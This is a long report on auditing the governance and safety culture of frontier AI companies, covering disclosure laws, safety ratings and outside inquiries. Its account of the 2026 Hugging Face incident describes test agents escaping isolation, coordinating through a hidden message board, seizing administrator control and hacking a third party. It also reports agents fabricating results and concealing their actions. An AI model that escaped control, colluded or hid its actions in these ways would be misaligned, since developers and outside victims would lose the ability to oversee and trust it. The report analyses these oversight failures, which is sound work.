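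Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose their financial relationships, standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, to make auditors less dependent on it. They want a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

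Gujarat's central fund is the best-tested alternative. AI developers could pay a compulsory fee into a similar fund, and an independent body could appoint the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of their work. This would suit checks of records, such as whether a safety committee had approved a release. Two teams could check separately, and the fund could pay a bonus if they agreed. It would suit judgements of culture less well, because an interview is harder to repeat than a water sample, and a bonus for agreement might encourage both teams to write bland reports.

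Randomly assigning auditors would also be difficult, since few firms have the expertise to audit a leading AI developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI developer probably would.

Governments could also audit AI companies themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They think private auditors under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing governance and security. Their comparison describes how industries divide auditing between public and private bodies, but does not measure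 which arrangement works best.

Gujarat's old audit system was also a private market under public oversight. The regulator certified the auditors, but they still invented results. If governments leave governance audits of AI companies to private firms, someone will have to check a sample of the audits as well as the auditors' qualifications.

### Who decides what the public learns

When AI companies give assessors confidential information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, while other results appear only as brief passages in documents companies release with their models. According to NPR, there are no common standards for what these reports must include.

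Companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A report that explained how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals, and one that described a company's computer security could help thieves steal the model. Details of training methods are also valuable to competitors. A column in the Indian newspaper Financial Express says companies also worry about lawsuits and damage to their reputations. These are weaker reasons for secrecy, because an audit that could never embarrass a company would put little pressure on it.

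The leading companies accept in principle that evaluators should have some freedom to publish. The same column reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for letting evaluators publish key findings without editorial control, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. Deciding what to publish will be harder when a company claims that a damaging finding is also dangerous to release. The columnist proposes that an independent security expert decide what to remove from the public version. Readers would still see the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts, and a note of any serious disagreement with the company.

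Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing a summary or an edited report while giving the full version to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A record of every change the company requested would help outsiders distinguish factual corrections from attempts to influence the conclusions.

An audit can change what a firm does even if it isn't published. The auditors in Gujarat sent their reports to the plants and the regulator, and pollution fell because the regulator could shut a plant down. An AI company that has invited its own auditor faces no such penalty, so a bad report may have no consequences for it unless customers, investors or insurers can read it.

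## What disclosure rules and public ratings reveal about AI companies

Some of what an auditor would want to know about an AI company is becoming public without an audit. The European Union and three American states have adopted rules that require the largest developers to describe how they manage severe risks, and two nonprofits grade companies on what they disclose. As of December 2026, none of these rules requires a company to let outside auditors examine how it is run, but Illinois's law will from 2028.

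### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety rules, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require signatories to write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which oversees the Act's extra duties for the Commission.

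They must also decide who is responsible for risk, and the Code describes an arrangement that would normally satisfy this requirement. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and another executive, who runs neither, monitors how they handle those risks. Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate. In the earlier example of a model that helps users break into a hospital's network, the head of product would be responsible for dealing with the problem, and an executive who wasn't in charge of the launch would monitor the response.

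Measure 8.3 of the Code requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". It lists possible signs, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use and managers act on, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. This is close to what nuclear regulators mean by safety culture. But the signs are only examples. A company doesn't have to run a survey or reach a particular score, and no outsider has to check.

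The Code is stricter about models. Independent evaluators must test a model for severe risks unless it is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators must not depend financially on the company. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had to examine OpenAI's Astra. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can do this themselves.

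California's law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with revenue above $500 million that trains very large models must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out and how the company uses third parties to assess risks. With each new model, the company must also report whether it used outside evaluators, though it can comply by reporting that it used none.

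SB 53 covers some risks that tests of public products would miss. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), companies it covers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face's systems was an internal model.

The law also protects employees who blow the whistle if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A safety tester would probably qualify, but a salesperson who noticed that Brazilian customers could get past an English-language filter probably would not.

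New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's law and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce them. The office can also make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether New York requires an outside audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the state required only one, when a developer first became large enough to be covered by the law. But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers.

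From January 2028, Illinois's law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, which must cover internal governance. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, companies will publish redacted summaries and give the full reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

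| Rules | Outside test of the model | Outside audit of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions | No; outside assurance "as appropriate" |
| California, SB 53 | No; the company reports whether it used outside evaluators | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No; same reporting as California | Accounts differ; at most one audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | No; the framework must cover third-party evaluations | Yes, yearly, against the company's own framework |

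OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Even if they can, two auditors might still reach different conclusions.

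A bigger weakness is that each company writes the framework its auditor will use. An auditor can look for approvals if the framework requires the safety committee to approve every release, but almost anything complies with a framework that allows the company to consult the committee "where appropriate". If a framework didn't mention risk culture, an auditor would have nothing to check it against.

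Members of Congress have also made three major proposals, none of which is law yet. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and one would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026, so these do not cover OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October. It also sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about from A to F, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged their grades.

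Governance, one of the six areas, has four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company discloses, how good the policy is, and what has happened to people who raised concerns. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit.

The Institute's staff assessed the quality of whistleblowing policies by scoring 29 features from 0 to 10. They took most of the features from an international standard, business guidelines and an EU directive, and added some specific to AI, such as protection for people who report that evaluators have been deceived.

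| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | No |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | Yes, but not on whistleblowing |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their full policies. Google does not, but it scored between the two because it described its policy in the survey. Meta said in its answers that it was developing a procedure to let staff report AI risks anonymously. So part of the gap between these four companies and the rest comes from their willingness to answer questions.

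Companies scored worst on checking whether their reporting systems work. None got any points for measuring the system's performance, having an outsider certify it, or watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation. Only Anthropic scored more than 2 for letting anonymous reporters and investigators write to each other, although California requires large developers to have an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the Institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some of these companies may have systems they haven't described.

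The panel also found that a good policy did not guarantee good treatment. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, yet the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling exposed her to a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The evidence on Google included two complaints of retaliation or unfair dismissal in Britain. Google disputed both, and a judge later dismissed one. Several cases across the nine companies involved sexual misconduct or military contracts rather than hazardous models. These cases may show how managers treat people who complain, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen to a tester who tried to delay a launch.

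The Institute suggests a benchmark for good practice: an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It lists no such survey for any of the nine companies in its evidence on reporting culture. The Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it relies on documents.

### Who can stop a release

The panel's remarks on who can stop a release are more useful to an auditor than the grades, because they raise questions that the auditor should be able to answer from company records. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without top executives' agreement. Meta's framework gave the board no stated power over releases. The panel found no defined decision-maker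 or oversight body at xAI and concluded that the company's risk thresholds were in effect non-binding.

Anthropic has an unusual check on its board. A trust of five people with no financial stake in the company can choose and remove a growing share of the directors. The trust could influence who runs the company, but choosing directors is a slow way to stop a particular model.

OpenAI's arrangement looks better when the board is included. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a board committee can review management's decisions and that the board can reverse them, which would include decisions to overrule safety advisers. This safeguard depends on directors hearing about a dispute in time. An auditor could ask how often the advisers had been overruled and how soon the committee had learned of it.

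### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, read only the companies' safety frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice, 25% for a sparse account, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, 75% for a detailed one, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two more reviewed every score.

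The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the people who do so. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Companies could therefore improve their governance scores a great deal by copying promises that their competitors have already made.

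Most frameworks described how the company decides whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They included much less about who could challenge the decision. Eight companies scored zero on whether they had an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic promised that outsiders would review whether it had followed its procedures about once a year, but not whether those procedures kept risk low.

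Three criteria covered risk culture: what leaders say about risk, how staff deal with risk in their daily work, and whether people can speak up. On daily work, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it promised safety drills, interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and attention to risk in everyday tasks. Anthropic got 50% for regular security training, and xAI got 50% partly because it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

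Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on speaking up. Both promised anonymous reporting. Anthropic also promised protection from retaliation and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%.

These numbers measure what companies wrote about culture, which is mostly what Schein calls espoused values. A company that planned drills but never held them would get the same score as one that held them every month. A low score also doesn't prove that a culture is poor, since a company may train its engineers well without mentioning it in a policy on catastrophic risk.

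### Where the ratings disagree

Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | Index, governance | Index, safety framework | Stelling and colleagues, governance | Stelling and colleagues, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 12% | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C− | 15% | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | 16% |

Both ratings put Anthropic first on governance and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues gave those three similar scores, and one-step differences in the Index may not mean much either. If one of four experts changed a company's grade from C to B, the average would rise by 0.25 points, almost the whole distance between C and C+. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

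xAI shows how a framework can make a company look better than it is. With equal weights, its scores on the three culture criteria would average 58%, close to Anthropic's 63%. Yet the Index gave xAI an F for governance and 1 out of 10 for its whistleblowing policy. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual evaluation report, although the company had promised in its framework to share such results.

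Conversely, raters can mark a company down for leaving a promise out of one document even though another contains it. Stelling and colleagues marked OpenAI down because its framework did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. But OpenAI's separate policy on raising concerns bans retaliation, and the Index gave that policy full marks for the ban. The promise protects employees equally well in either document.

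The two ratings also differ in date. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with one that dropped a promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The Index takes this change into account, and its panel criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for similar retreats. Anyone using the two ratings to follow a company over time could mistake a difference in method for a change in the company.

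When the ratings agree, they confirm each other less than two separate assessments would. The Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own panel chose the grades. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which Stelling and colleagues ranked second on governance and third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. But a firm would not normally accept an auditor who had helped write the policy under review.

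### What a rating from documents can miss

Outsiders can easily see when a company changes the wording of its safety framework, but it is hard for them to tell whether its practices changed too. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review risks. The next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and the company's score fell. Google may have weakened its oversight, or it may have kept the same councils and stopped naming them. An auditor inside the company could find out by asking for the councils' minutes.

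Ratings also depend on what companies in each country normally publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. Chinese regulators rely more on binding rules, official standards and drafts that companies follow before they become law. The Institute gave its experts a guide to this system and warned that it may partly explain a lack of voluntary promises from Chinese companies. The experts still disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies.

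All three companies got an F, which on the panel's scale means that accountability is absent or exists in name only, but the evidence shows only that outsiders cannot tell whether this is true. Mistral, a French company, says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it does not publish the policy. European rules may not change this much. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to show their full frameworks to the AI Office, but they need only publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce risk, so a company could satisfy its regulator and still fail a rating based on public documents.

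Raters can fairly mark a company down for not publishing its whistleblowing policy, even if the company is well run, because customers and prospective employees cannot rely on a protection they cannot read. But the lower mark does not measure how the company's managers behave.

Published promises are most useful when outsiders can see whether the company keeps them. Outsiders could see that the report on Grok 4 was missing, but they could not easily have found out whether xAI had surveyed its employees, or whether a tester's warning had reached the person deciding on the release.

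## What inquiries inside AI companies have shown

Nobody can tell from a safety framework alone whether a company follows it. In 2026 a few outsiders were able to investigate further because AI companies let them use unreleased models, read internal records and question staff. They learned a great deal about how the companies' AI agents behave but much less about how managers make decisions, mostly because their agreements with the companies did not cover management decisions.

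### METR's report on four companies

In May 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assesses the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they were using AI internally. Because this access extends beyond public products, it guards against what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

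METR judged it plausible that agents at the four companies were both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves and no human is aware of it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped test environments, some made up results, and some tried to hide what they had done.

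The forty-four incidents show that the problem extended beyond one badly run company. But they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that looks hard for misbehaviour and records it will have more incidents to share than one that doesn't.

METR studied the models' abilities, their alignment and how well the companies monitored them. Monitoring depends partly on management, because an alert helps only if somebody reads it and has the authority to act. In the month METR published its report, a team at OpenAI noticed agents doing something they were not supposed to do.

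### The warnings OpenAI had

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation escaped, worked together and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and summarised it the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, OpenAI acknowledged that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Many of these signs involved a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal system, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

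| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account gives no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a hacking test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared system | They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
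| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

By 5 July, at least some people at OpenAI had known about the message board for more than a month. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and its significance. They treated the outage as a security fault. Rebuilding the system happened to erase the board, but agents had made a new one by 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began three days later. Managers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had similarly cleaned up after leaks without finding out why they kept happening.

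OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it took expertise from several teams. This is plausible. A security engineer who traces odd network activity to a hacking test may conclude that the test is working as intended. An alignment researcher might be more alarmed to learn that agents meant to work alone were passing each other messages. If the two don't share what they know, the company can make a bad decision even when each of them has acted sensibly.

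There are other plausible explanations. The on-call staff may have doubted that they had the authority to stop an expensive test. They may have been under pressure to finish it. Or people at OpenAI may have seen so many agents cheat that another example didn't seem worth reporting. OpenAI could fix the first problem with a clearer rule about who can stop a test, but it would have to change its priorities to fix the second and its habits to fix the third.

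Hindsight also makes it hard to judge the decision to let the test continue. The decision may have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew, if they had handled a hundred alerts in June and nearly all were harmless. It is much harder to defend if they had hardly ever traced an alert to agents moving through the company's network. OpenAI did not say which was closer to the truth.

OpenAI has since put a lot of effort into detection. It already had software that monitored the written reasoning of some of its models, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. A tool did raise the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the test continued.

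A new rule about stopping tests therefore looks more important than the extra monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI is also setting out which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear before.

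OpenAI has been fairly frank about this, though not entirely consistent. In the technical report it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". It also said it was still reviewing the processes and working practices that had shaped its response. That review, which OpenAI is conducting itself, covers most of what an auditor of management would want to know.

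### What METR could examine

OpenAI also brought in outsiders. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' conduct and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were any of them in use or intended for release?
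- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

All seven are about the agents or the test. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether its planned remedies would work. It also excluded the earlier misbehaviour in training and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI's own network.

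OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. News reports such as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave a shorter period, starting on 7 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed came from that week. The alert of 27 June fell within the official dates, but none of the questions was about how staff had handled it.

Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

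Time and access affected what the investigators concluded. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them a much fuller set of nearly 1,200. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage of some large project. They then learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

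If the inquiry had ended after two days, as first planned, three careful people would have published an honest report that contained a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. But they were not entitled to return, and another company might have left the first version uncorrected.

Even with six days, they could not read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these assistants often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that the assistants had lied. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished.

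An inquiry into management would have been far smaller. Perhaps a few dozen people saw the message board in May, answered the alert in June or restarted the tests in July, and investigators could have read their messages without help from a model. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but the conversations were about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had compiled the records. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's inquiry into Texas City, by contrast, also examined management.

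OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the terms. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the text didn't explain, and it wrote that OpenAI had not. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an accident. METR acknowledges that this affected some of its judgements about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The same pressure would probably be stronger in an inquiry into management, because a report naming managers who had ignored a warning would embarrass a company more than a finding that its agents had cheated.

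METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so everything the public knows about who noticed what in May and June comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent such embarrassing facts, so they are probably true, but it may have left out others.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people close to the investigation. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said in the New York Times article republished by The Indian Express that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that a company with strong incentives of its own had chosen the investigators and decided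 what they saw. OpenAI replied to such concerns by calling the collaboration an important precedent, and said it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

METR had proposed something more ambitious in July. As The Decoder describes it, independent researchers would run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour, interview staff and judge whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. This could take weeks or months. But METR's aim was mainly to explain why agents misbehave and how training made them that way. Even if OpenAI had agreed to all of it, the investigators might not have asked the following questions:

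- Whom did the team that saw the message board in May tell, and what did that person do?
- Could the on-call staff have stopped the test on 27 June without anyone's permission?
- Did the cost of stopping, or a deadline, affect their advice?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and did they know about the alert ten days earlier?
- Did anyone argue for a longer pause, and what happened to the argument?

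Without the answers, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its culture contributed to the incident. California's attorney general has nevertheless said that it did.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He blamed the Hugging Face hack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

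No court has ruled on these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation.

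OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He said OpenAI took the problem seriously and would continue to work with Bonta's office.

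The published facts support part of the state's case, but "ignored or missed" covers two different failings. Staff investigated the June alert and decided to carry on, while the leaders who handled the July outage apparently missed the message board. Neither fact shows that the reason was a preference for growth. The Baker Panel had the same difficulty judging BP's motives.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says the changes it was making caused significant cost and delay. This is some evidence that its leaders will give up speed for safety, but weaker evidence about their priorities in June, before the public knew anything had gone wrong.

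Bonta also said the attack was only one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK explains that the figure comes from OpenAI's statement to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is alarming, but like the chemical company's "learning events", it may partly reflect conscientious reporting. If regulators treat a high count as proof of a bad safety culture, companies will have a reason to record fewer incidents.

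METR's earlier report found misbehaving agents at several companies, which gives Pusateri's defence some support. The defence answers the charge that OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous better than the charge that its staff had warnings and let the tests continue. It is not known how often other companies have let tests continue despite warnings.

The lawsuit could still produce answers to questions that METR had no chance to ask, because a party to an American civil case can usually demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents. But many of the documents and much of the testimony may stay confidential, and the parties may settle. A judge could also decide both legal claims without ruling on the company's culture. To find that OpenAI misled the public, for example, the court would need to compare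 its statements with its tests, but it would not need to learn why its managers behaved as they did.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which the company's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. The leaders said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, encouraged debate about safety, and would remain very forgiving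 of good-faith mistakes. They gave no further details, saying that employment matters are generally private.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that managers told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. The three researchers' open letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires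 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and nobody else has described the conversations the researchers are relying on. Both accounts could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

Their earlier public statements don't do much to explain the dismissals either. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI may have tolerated open criticism and dismissed the researchers for another reason, but it is just as possible that it stopped tolerating such criticism.

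An auditor with access to personnel records could check whether the policy clearly forbade what the three had done, whether colleagues who shared similar material had kept their jobs, and whether the researchers had criticised the people who opened the investigation. The auditor could not learn any of this from OpenAI's written ban on retaliation.

Whatever the motive, the dismissals may have made other staff more cautious. Wang wrote that people still at OpenAI would conclude that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with such groups. Its assurances will probably help only if staff can tell which information they may share. Nobody has published a survey of how safe OpenAI's staff felt speaking up before or after October, so the size of any effect is unknown.

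Employees' willingness to help matters especially for outside inquiries. METR's investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they had to ask for records, and they credited forthcoming researchers with helping them understand what they received. If those researchers come to think that helping an auditor could get them fired, the next team may learn less from the same formal access.

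### What the newer commitments cover

The three researchers urged OpenAI in their letter to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company. OpenAI replied that it was completing contracts with such assessors, was committed to embedding them and would announce details within weeks. The six developers had also pledged in September to have outsiders assess their safety practices, and Anthropic had an arrangement with Accenture.

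METR carried out a second risk assessment exercise between August and October. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce evidence on what a company's internal incidents show about its models, whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

| Inquiry or commitment | Models | Safeguards | The firm's decisions and culture |
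|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies (May 2026) | Yes | Yes, mainly monitoring | Little, beyond how companies use AI |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation (August) | Yes | No | No |
| Pledge by six developers (September) | Could be included | Could be included | Could be included, as part of "safety practices" |
| OpenAI's promise to embed assessors (October) | Details to follow | Details to follow | Details to follow |
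| METR's proposal for future assessments | Yes | Yes | Partly, through records of incidents |

The September pledge is broad enough to include governance and culture, but a company could also keep it by hiring someone only to test its models. Assessors who work inside a company can better study its decisions because they can see how people react when a test goes badly. How much they learn will depend on whether they are allowed to attend meetings, read messages and talk to staff without a manager present. An assessor who works inside the company but is limited to a fixed list of questions about models would be in much the same position as METR was in July.

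None of METR's inquiries set out to check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. METR does review developers' risk assessments, but a reviewer can find a company's reasoning about risk sound without knowing whether its managers kept their promises. Anthropic promised in its 2025 framework to have outside compliance reviews, and Illinois will require them from 2028. At OpenAI, a reviewer could start with the new rule on severe alerts, picking several alerts from the log and finding out how long the activity behind each one kept running and who allowed it to restart.

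## What an audit of the firm would examine and how its findings could shape goals

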